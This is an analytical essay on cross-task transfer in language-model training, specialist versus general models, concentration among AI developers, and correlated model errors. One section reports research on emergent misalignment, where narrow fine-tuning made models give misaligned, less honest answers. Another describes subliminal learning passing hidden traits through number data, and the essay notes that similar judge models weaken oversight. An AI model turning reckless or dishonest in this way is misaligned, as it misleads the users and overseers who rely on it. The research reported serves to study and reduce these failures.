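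More leaderboard scores won't settle the question while every large developer works on every skill at once. Settling it requires a case where someone works on only one skill, as researchers do in training experiments, and then checks whether scores on the others change.

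## Whether training on one task improves others

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a copy of a model on one subject, change nothing else, and test the copy on other subjects. If training on mathematics also improves answers about medicine, the two skills have something in common, as in Epoch AI's deep world. If it improves only mathematics, a developer has to train each skill separately, as in the contingent world.

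Nearly all these experiments start with a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on text about medicine, law and programming. They measure the effect of adapting a general model to a narrow purpose, and provide much less evidence about whether pre-training on one subject helps with another.

### Mathematics as the only subject

Developers adapt models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For mathematics, success usually means a correct final answer.

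Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used each method to train a separate copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights. Both copies trained on the same mathematics problems. The supervised copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions, while the other copy received only the correct answers to check its attempts against. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four tests in each group.

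| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores in all three groups, while supervised fine-tuning more than halved the scores in the last group. The paper lists 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the middle row, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. The finding holds with either number.

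Some of the improvement may not be new ability. Reinforcement learning raised the planning score from 10.7 to 65.4, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the middle row. Supervised fine-tuning raised it just as far. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. It may have taught the model to reason before answering, or to give its answer in a form the test could mark. On the other three tests in that row, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 9.5 points, and the medical score rose by only 2.6.

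Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that those tuned with reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently. They measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics, which can mislead when one of those gains starts from a low score. A third copy, trained on short solutions without long reasoning, scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tasks. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored only 79.6, although it did better on three of the four tests. The short-solution copy's transfer score is high because it improved very little in mathematics and made the same jump in planning, so the raw test scores are a better guide.

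A follow-up study with the same mathematics data found a less regular pattern. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics in both models, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, but on a graduate-level science test, the supervised copy of Qwen scored higher than the copies trained with reinforcement learning.

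Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, while Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from any training that taught it how to answer. The worked solutions also came from a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think they suited the smaller Qwen better than they suited Gemma. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that Gemma's design makes transfer harder, though it is still a reason to doubt any general rule about training on mathematics.

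Cheng and colleagues also examined how the training changed Qwen's solutions by collecting 16 attempts at each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, then grouping the attempts by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Most of the change was in how often the model used approaches it already had. About 13 per cent of the trained model's attempts used an approach absent from the original 16, but 16 attempts could easily miss an approach the original model used only occasionally.

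Training on one task can improve performance on some tasks and harm it on others just by changing how often a model uses each method. Suppose a model uses algebra on half its attempts and searches every possibility on the other half, and carries out both methods perfectly. Training on problems that reward algebra raises algebra's share to 90 per cent. Success on a new task that only algebra can solve then rises from 50 to 90 per cent, while success on a task that only a full search can solve falls from 50 to 10 per cent, even though the model has neither learned nor forgotten a method. If it gets ten attempts at the second task, it still succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, so a benchmark that allows one attempt exaggerates the loss.

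Training on one task can improve performance on another because the same approach happens to work for both, which weakens positive transfer as evidence for a single underlying ability.

Studies that trained models on one subject at a time support this more modest interpretation. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) examined models further trained only in mathematics or programming. On average, they improved by 11.08 per cent in mathematics and 5.82 per cent in programming, but declined by 0.27 per cent on tasks that depend on a lot of factual knowledge. Training on those tasks, however, did carry over to mathematics and programming. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1 per cent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, whereas Huan and colleagues had found that reinforcement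 learning on mathematics raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained in other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained in those subjects directly. The paper suggests that pre-training had already given the models deep knowledge of the first three, which almost any further training could bring out. If so, many of the apparent links between subjects reflect knowledge from pre-training rather than skills carried over from one subject to another.

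### Practice in one environment or many

Agent tasks are a harder test of transfer because the model has to keep track of a task over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model in one of four simulated environments (a household, an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle and a science laboratory), then tested it in the other three. The table shows success rates in per cent. Figures with a plus sign are percentage-point gains in the training environment.

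| Trained in | Household | Shop | Box puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | +60.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | +28.7 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Box puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | +35.7 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | +20.2 |

All twelve scores in the untrained environments fell. Training in the household lowered them the most overall, even though a household resembles a laboratory more than a box puzzle does. Liu and colleagues think agents keep more of their other skills when the training environment makes them plan further ahead and sift through more information. To test whether more information helps, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training. The agent trained in the shop then scored 25.8 in the household, above its starting score, instead of 17.0. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from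 the agent relying too much on the details of one environment.

By contrast, training a much larger model on office work improved its software engineering. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on resolving problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

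The trained model worked more carefully. It ran formal tests in 73.3 per cent of its attempts on the software tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent for the original model, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. One task in a separate tool-use benchmark asked how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a store. The trained model divided views by clicks, while the original divided clicks by views, got rates above 100 per cent, noted that this was strange and continued anyway. Checking whether a result makes sense is as useful in office work as in software projects, so this habit could plausibly transfer.

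Despite the overall gain, the trained model did worse on some tasks. The benchmark has 731 tasks, so the net improvement was about 42. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved, perhaps partly by chance.

The experiment has no copy of the model trained on the same amount of software work, so we can't tell how efficient the office training was. It was also a single run by Surge AI, the company that made the tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 attempts at office tasks by Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer. Some of its better habits could have come from Kimi K2.6 rather than from office work.

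Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on one environment at a time. The office collection covered 27 categories, and successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. Differences in task variety, task length and model size could each explain why one study found harm and the other found a benefit.

Surge AI has since trained another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks, all of them programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 67.4 to 82.0 per cent in a harness it had not used in training. In one task, the model had to solve physics equations without a reference answer. It checked its program on a made-up problem whose exact answer it knew, although its training contained no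 such equations.

However, all six benchmarks test agents on computing tasks, so they would not have detected a decline in conversational ability or medical knowledge. Even within programming, *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice on short programs transferred poorly to repairing whole software projects and helped less than practice at writing documentation inside such projects, so the form of the work seems to matter at least as much as its subject.

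### Specialists against general models

Transfer experiments measure how much a model improves at tasks it wasn't trained on. A company choosing a product has the simpler concern of whether a specialist or a general model does the job better. Programming contests allow unusually clear comparisons between the two because a computer marks the answers.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The general model o1 had a rating of 1,673 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. OpenAI built o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming and adding a procedure that people had designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The procedure generated thousands of programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose which to submit. These additions raised the rating to 2,214. A later general model, o3, reached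 2,724 without the procedure.

The same thing happened at the 2024 olympiad. The specialised system scored 213 out of 600 with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also learned part of the hand-built strategy during training. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

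Specialising o1 added 541 rating points, and o3, a newer general model, scored another 510 points higher. This shows that a specialist can lose its lead to the next general model, but not that specialisation had stopped working. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version of o3 that took the olympiad test had seen more recent data. A fair test of specialisation would have given o3 the same additions as o1.

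Later systems suggest that such additions still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general OpenAI model reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems when combined with the team's own selection procedure. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specialised NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 during the 2026 olympiad, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The NVIDIA run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up to 760 advanced chips.

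With one attempt per problem, the general model GLM-5.2 still scored higher on the 2025 problems than NVIDIA's specialist, at 66.0 per cent against 59.4. The specialist had learned from solutions that GLM-5.2 wrote. The specialist achieved its olympiad score by generating many candidate answers, receiving marks for some of them and trying again, so we can't tell from the live result what GLM-5.2 would have scored with the same procedure and chips.

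The same project provides the best evidence that specialisation can make up for a model's smaller size. NVIDIA's specialist has 30 billion weights, and its general model has 550 billion. After training, the specialist scored 48.5 per cent on the 2025 olympiad with single attempts, while the general model scored 45.5 before any specialised training. The specialist also came within three points of the general model on two other sets of contest problems. This supports the economic case for specialists, because a customer who needs only contest programming could use a far smaller model. But the specialist learned from 1.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model, so its low running cost depended on another developer's expensive training.

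Medicine is harder to score, and the comparisons conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, and from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence won on all five criteria. For accuracy, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. Its margin was largest for the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points.

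The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers checked for this bias, and the specialist still led among physicians without accounts. It also led on questions from HealthBench, an independent benchmark, though its accuracy margin there fell to 14.1 points. GPT-5.5 also tended to give shorter answers, which physicians generally rated lower for accuracy.

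On other medical tests, general models do better than specialised medical ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) evaluated 38 models and found the general ones consistently ahead, with GPT-5.2 highest at 39.2 per cent. The paper attributes this to the general models' greater size and broader training. Scores for smaller models were much closer, with the specialised MedGemma 27B at 5.9 per cent and the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models also beat OpenEvidence on tests of clinical judgement.

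Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the models differ in age. *Medmarks* (2026), another medical benchmark, left out some specialised models because their developers had built them on outdated general ones. Including them would have made specialisation look worse than it is.

These results make more sense if we separate medical training from medical engineering. Extra training on medical text has not made up for using a smaller or older model. But a tool that finds the right guideline and cites it clearly can still give doctors better answers, even if a general model writes them. The specialist company then has a better product but no independent source of medical ability.

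### Narrow training with a broad effect

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject its developer had in mind. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect with a different model and subject. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers in a general evaluation from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the fine-tuned model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original model. This reduced the misaligned rate to between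 20 and 25 per cent. The adjustment could hardly have worked if fine-tuning had rebuilt the model's internal representation of honesty.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers could partly predict which questions would be affected from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. Among the prompts they compared, the training shifted that activity in similar ways for the narrow finance or coding prompts and for unrelated evaluation questions.

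This is evidence of integration within a single model, but of its dispositions more than its skills. A model that gives reckless advice on many subjects has not become better or worse at chemistry. The result is still hard to explain under the scatter picture, because a model made of isolated areas of expertise should not become dishonest in other areas after training on finance. Three separately built tools would be safer in this respect, since retraining the document reader could not change the search agent unless both used the same model.

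### What companies with narrow goals would end up building

Suppose one company trains a model only for coding, another only for law and a third only for chemistry. If training on one task transferred fully to others, all three companies would build much the same general model. If nothing transferred, they would build three separate models, each with only the skill it was trained for.

The experiments support a view between these extremes. Training on one task improves performance on others that benefit from the same habits, such as checking a result or keeping track of a long job. It often does little for factual knowledge or harms skills that need a different approach. The coding company would therefore get some unintended improvement in office work, but it couldn't count on better answers about tax law. It might also make its model worse at tasks its customers never give it, and it would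 have little reason to look for the damage or repair it.

The contest results give such companies a reason to keep returning to the general models. A specialized model can beat general models of its own generation, but its owner has to repeat the work when a stronger general model comes out. A company with a good medical library can move it to the new model fairly easily, while one that relied on extra training has to train again. Either way, small companies with narrow goals would still depend on whoever builds the general models, and connecting their products would combine different tools and ways of working more than different knowledge.

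## How many independent sources of capability there are

If small companies with narrow goals depend on the developers of general models, it matters how many developers there are and how much their models differ. Five developers may rent chips from the same few companies, two brands may sell the same model, and two models with no common history may make the same mistakes. The number of independent sources therefore depends on whether one counts chip owners, developers, models or distinct sets of mistakes.

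### Shares of chips, training runs and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. But the owners often leave model building to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own.

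Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who used the chips in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers. The table lists the former xAI as SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
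| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The last column divides each developer's compute by 16 million, the estimate of all working AI compute in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers together have about 38 per cent. If chips take six months to install instead of three, the working total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to 51 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that their combined share was probably below half. Much of the remaining compute is used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers, or run models from smaller developers.

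The largest developers' share of world compute may grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Once they held nearly all the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

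Another common figure covers the whole cloud market rather than AI alone. ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 61 per cent of that market, measured by spending on cloud infrastructure. This spending came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), and AI services make up only about a third of the business. Newer providers such as CoreWeave are also taking business from the three leaders.

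Large training runs indicate the number of builders more directly. Epoch AI identified 33 models, released by about mid-2025, whose training probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly half of what GPT-4 needed. Twelve organisations built them. OpenAI built eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up 58 per cent of the total.

Epoch AI inferred many of these compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and another 22 models might belong on the list. The threshold also stays fixed while frontier models use more compute. Grok-3 used about 46 times the minimum, so a company could make the list with a model far behind the frontier, and fewer than twelve organisations were able to train a frontier model.

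Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic built 49 of them, and a university working alone built only one. Epoch AI's staff choose which models count as notable, and they keep adding to the list. The report's research chapter lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's website lists 59 and 35. The American counts differ by nine models, which is about as many as Anthropic built in total by this count, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

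Use is the hardest thing to express as a share. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and about a billion each for Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Some people use more than one of these, so the sum of the figures is higher than the number of users. The Changelog (2026), a newsletter, gives ChatGPT 46.4 per cent of the market for AI assistants in May 2026, Gemini 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. It also gives Gemini 662 million monthly users and Claude 245 million. Dividing either user count by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so the shares appear to be percentages of all the assistants' user counts added together, which counts anyone who uses two assistants twice.

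Business customers overlap too. Among 85,000 companies whose payments the firm Ramp processes, 45 per cent pay Anthropic, but they may also pay OpenAI, and a company that spends ten dollars counts as much as one that spends a million. A small share of users can also account for most of the work. According to Understanding AI, 17.3 per cent of OpenAI's enterprise users used its coding agent Codex, but they accounted for 63.3 per cent of the text that enterprise users' requests consumed and produced.

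Economists' standard way to convert unequal shares into a single count is to square the shares, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. Applied to the five developers' shares of their combined compute, this gives 4.5, meaning the compute is spread about as evenly as it would be among four or five developers of equal size. None of the measures shows either one dominant builder or the hundreds of independent ones expected under the scatter picture.

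### Many changes of lead among a few firms

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Ordinary release schedules could produce most of this turnover. Suppose three equally good laboratories each release a model every six months, with the releases spaced two months apart. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so each release would beat the previous one by about 2.3 points. The lead would then change hands every two months, even though no laboratory gained on the others and no one outside the three ever led. Rapid turnover therefore shows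 only that the leading laboratories are close together, and it can happen within a closed group.

The count of 17 is also of models rather than companies, and a company often breaks its own record. From GPT-5 onwards, the record holders in Epoch AI's table of models were roughly as follows.

| Released | Model | Developer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
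| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

OpenAI built six of these seven models, and Google's model led for only about three weeks. No model holds the lead for long, but OpenAI held it on this index for most of those months.

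OpenAI's lead was often too small to mean much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and it scored 155.6, only 0.3 points lower. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, just below GPT-5.5 Pro, whose 90 per cent range runs from 158.4 to 170.3. With slightly different test results, Anthropic could have had the top score twice.

A ranking based on people's preferences produced a different order. In March 2026, visitors to the Arena website, who compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, put Anthropic first with a rating of 1,503, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), according to Stanford HAI. The ratings work like those in chess, where

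expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

Anthropic's first-placed model leads OpenAI's fourth-placed model by 22 points, so it should win about 53 per cent of their comparisons. Even DeepSeek's model, 79 points behind Anthropic's, should win 39 per cent of their comparisons. The gaps are narrow partly because the votes measure which answer people prefer, and people choosing between two polite, competent answers may not notice differences that matter in a long programming task.

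These companies can stay close because they have similar amounts of compute, hire from one another, and can read or guess at much of what the others do. Outsiders can't easily join them because each attempt costs so much. Customers can switch between them, though. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year to $81 billion a year between January and October 2026, and Understanding AI suggests that it later grew more slowly partly because some customers had switched to OpenAI. A company with a lot of money but very little assurance of keeping its customers will probably feel pressure to copy whatever works for its rivals.

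### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify the models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, with a gap of 8 points on the index.

A lag of four months doesn't fit well with a gap of 8 points, since 8 points of progress take about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The length of the lag depends on how often new models are released and on whether it means the age of a closed model of equal strength or the time followers will need to reach the current frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Four to seven months seems a fairer summary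 than four.

Chinese models lag American ones by a similar amount. According to Epoch AI, every model that has set a record on the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

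A half-year lag makes it hard for anyone to keep a capability exclusive. In spring, the engineer who needs her bridges ranked would have to rent a system, but by autumn she could run an equally capable one on her own machines. We can't tell from the short lag how the followers caught up, though. They might have made the same discoveries independently, which would mean there are many sources of capability, or they might have learned from the leaders, which would mean there are few sources and capabilities spread from them quickly.

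Commercial power has spread much less than the technology. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, Epoch AI reports. According to ABC Color, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly rich countries, sees risks to competition in the concentration of advanced chips, data and data centres, but regards the market for models as dynamic, with new competitors appearing.

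### Models that descend from other models

Uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The site keeps a partial record of the models' ancestry, because people who upload a fine-tuned model can name the model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used this record to trace family trees among 1.86 million models. The trees range from very wide to almost unbranched.

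One study borrowed a method from biology to compare the traits of related models, using the information that uploaders publish about each one. Models resembled others in their own family more than those in different families. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. If each person who adapted a model had changed it in a random direction, the siblings should have been further from each other than from the parent. The siblings must have changed in similar ways, for instance when people narrowed a multilingual model to English, without anyone having arranged it.

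The study provides a good example of products converging without coordination, but they converged on traits such as licences, languages and documentation. It doesn't establish whether models with the same parent give the same wrong answers. It also depends on what uploaders chose to declare, so a model with an undeclared parent looks like an original.

Downloads give a better idea of which models people want. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads fell sharply over the period, while independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies gained share. Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries who mainly compress base models or adapt them to particular uses. An intermediary can attract many downloads without adding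 any knowledge, so part of the apparent spread comes from repackaged models.

Capability also passes between models that share no weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text generated by another. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six small models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1. Each small model drew capability from both its original Qwen or Llama model and R1, but a family tree based on weights leaves out R1. Such a tree would also leave out a source of NVIDIA's model for programming contests, which was trained on solutions from another developer's model.

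One experiment suggests that models inherit different things from a shared base than from another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened when both models had started from the same base, but generally not when they had started from different ones. Although useful skills can evidently pass between model families through written solutions, hidden quirks seem to need a shared base. This is one reason to expect more shared weaknesses within a family than between a teacher and an unrelated student.

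A developer can distill a model without its owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, so it had an interest in making the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. But if the practice is common, copying is part of the reason open-weight models lag so little, and a leader that sold access to fewer people would be harder to keep up with.

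Some copying may be unintentional. Research by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, suggests that AI has written slightly more than half of newly published online content since early 2025. Developers who collect recent web pages therefore collect their competitors' output along with their own. AI's share of training data is probably well below half, though, because developers filter what they collect and much of the available text is older.

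Improvements once spread between AI developers mainly through published methods, as the transformer did. This fit Hanson's prediction that improvements would spill over between teams. Developers now publish less. Stanford HAI reports that they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

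A well-organised outsider can still partly catch up with the leading developers using public knowledge. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion weights, and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks and mostly credits careful selection of training text. "Comparable" overstates OLMo's performance on at least one benchmark, a competition mathematics exam. The report's chart gives 78.1 per cent for OLMo 3 and 92.7 per cent for Grok 4, so the smaller model got about three times as many questions wrong.

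AI developers also depend on many of the same suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's rivals. An earthquake in Taiwan could hold up every laboratory at the same time. But sharing a chip manufacturer doesn't make models alike or cause them to give the same wrong answer about a contract.

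### Three models that are each right 80 per cent of the time

For someone combining models, the most relevant kind of independence is in their errors. Suppose three models each answer 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and a user takes the answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent. The majority answer is therefore right on 89.6 per cent of the questions, which reduces the error rate from 20 to 10.4 per cent without a better model.

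If the three models always fail on the same questions, the vote is right 80 per cent of the time, and the second and third models add cost but no accuracy. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. If the models fail together on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the vote is right (80 + 89.6) ÷ 2 = 84.8 per cent of the time.

A majority vote among three models can be less accurate than one of the models alone. Suppose errors always come in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs of models fails together on a different 10 per cent of the questions. Each model belongs to two pairs, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. But two models are wrong on 30 per cent of the questions, and if they always agree on the wrong answer, they outvote the third and the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time.

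An orchestrator that could always recognise a correct answer would need only one of the three to be right. If their errors were independent, it would do much better than a vote, succeeding on 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 99.2 per cent of the questions. If their errors coincided, it would succeed on only 80 per cent, because all three would fail on the same questions. The orchestrator's success rate is the upper limit on what an assembled system can achieve by choosing among answers, and it depends entirely on how the errors overlap.

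When models give numerical estimates, a simple formula converts the overlap into a number of sources. If n models have errors of equal size that average zero, and every pair of errors has correlation r, then averaging their estimates removes as much error as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

fully independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent models. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of additional models with the same correlation will bring the total to more than two. Adding a single model with unrelated errors would help more than adding the next thousand similar ones. So the four or five equal-sized developers implied by the compute figures could amount to fewer than two independent sources of judgement. The correlations of about 0.8 between the forecasting errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models would imply even fewer, but most of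 that correlation could come from the outcomes the forecasts have in common.

The engineer could run into this problem with her inspection reports. Suppose she buys document readers from two sellers, each of which misreads 5 per cent of crack widths, and she checks by hand wherever they disagree. If their errors were independent, both readers would be wrong on about five of 2,000 widths. If each reader also misread half of the widths the other got wrong, both would be wrong on 50. When both misread a width in the same way, she doesn't check it, and their agreement gives her a reason to trust the wrong value.

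### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, measured this overlap across more than 350 models, using two leaderboards and a task in which models screen job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, as one would expect from the family trees. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures were different.

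That second finding matters more for the strongest systems because different companies build them. In the job-screening task, if one employer's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next employer's model may do the same, even if the two employers deliberately bought from different developers.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. They were concerned with the use of one model to grade or supervise another, which fails if the supervisor has the same blind spots. They began with the problem that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In a simplified form,

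similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions and their answers are independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time have an expected agreement of 90.3 per cent, so if they agree on 93 per cent, their similarity is only about 0.28, even though they agree more often than the first pair. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of its single final answer.

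More capable models made more similar mistakes on this measure too. Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for differences in quality. When a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had learned different things.

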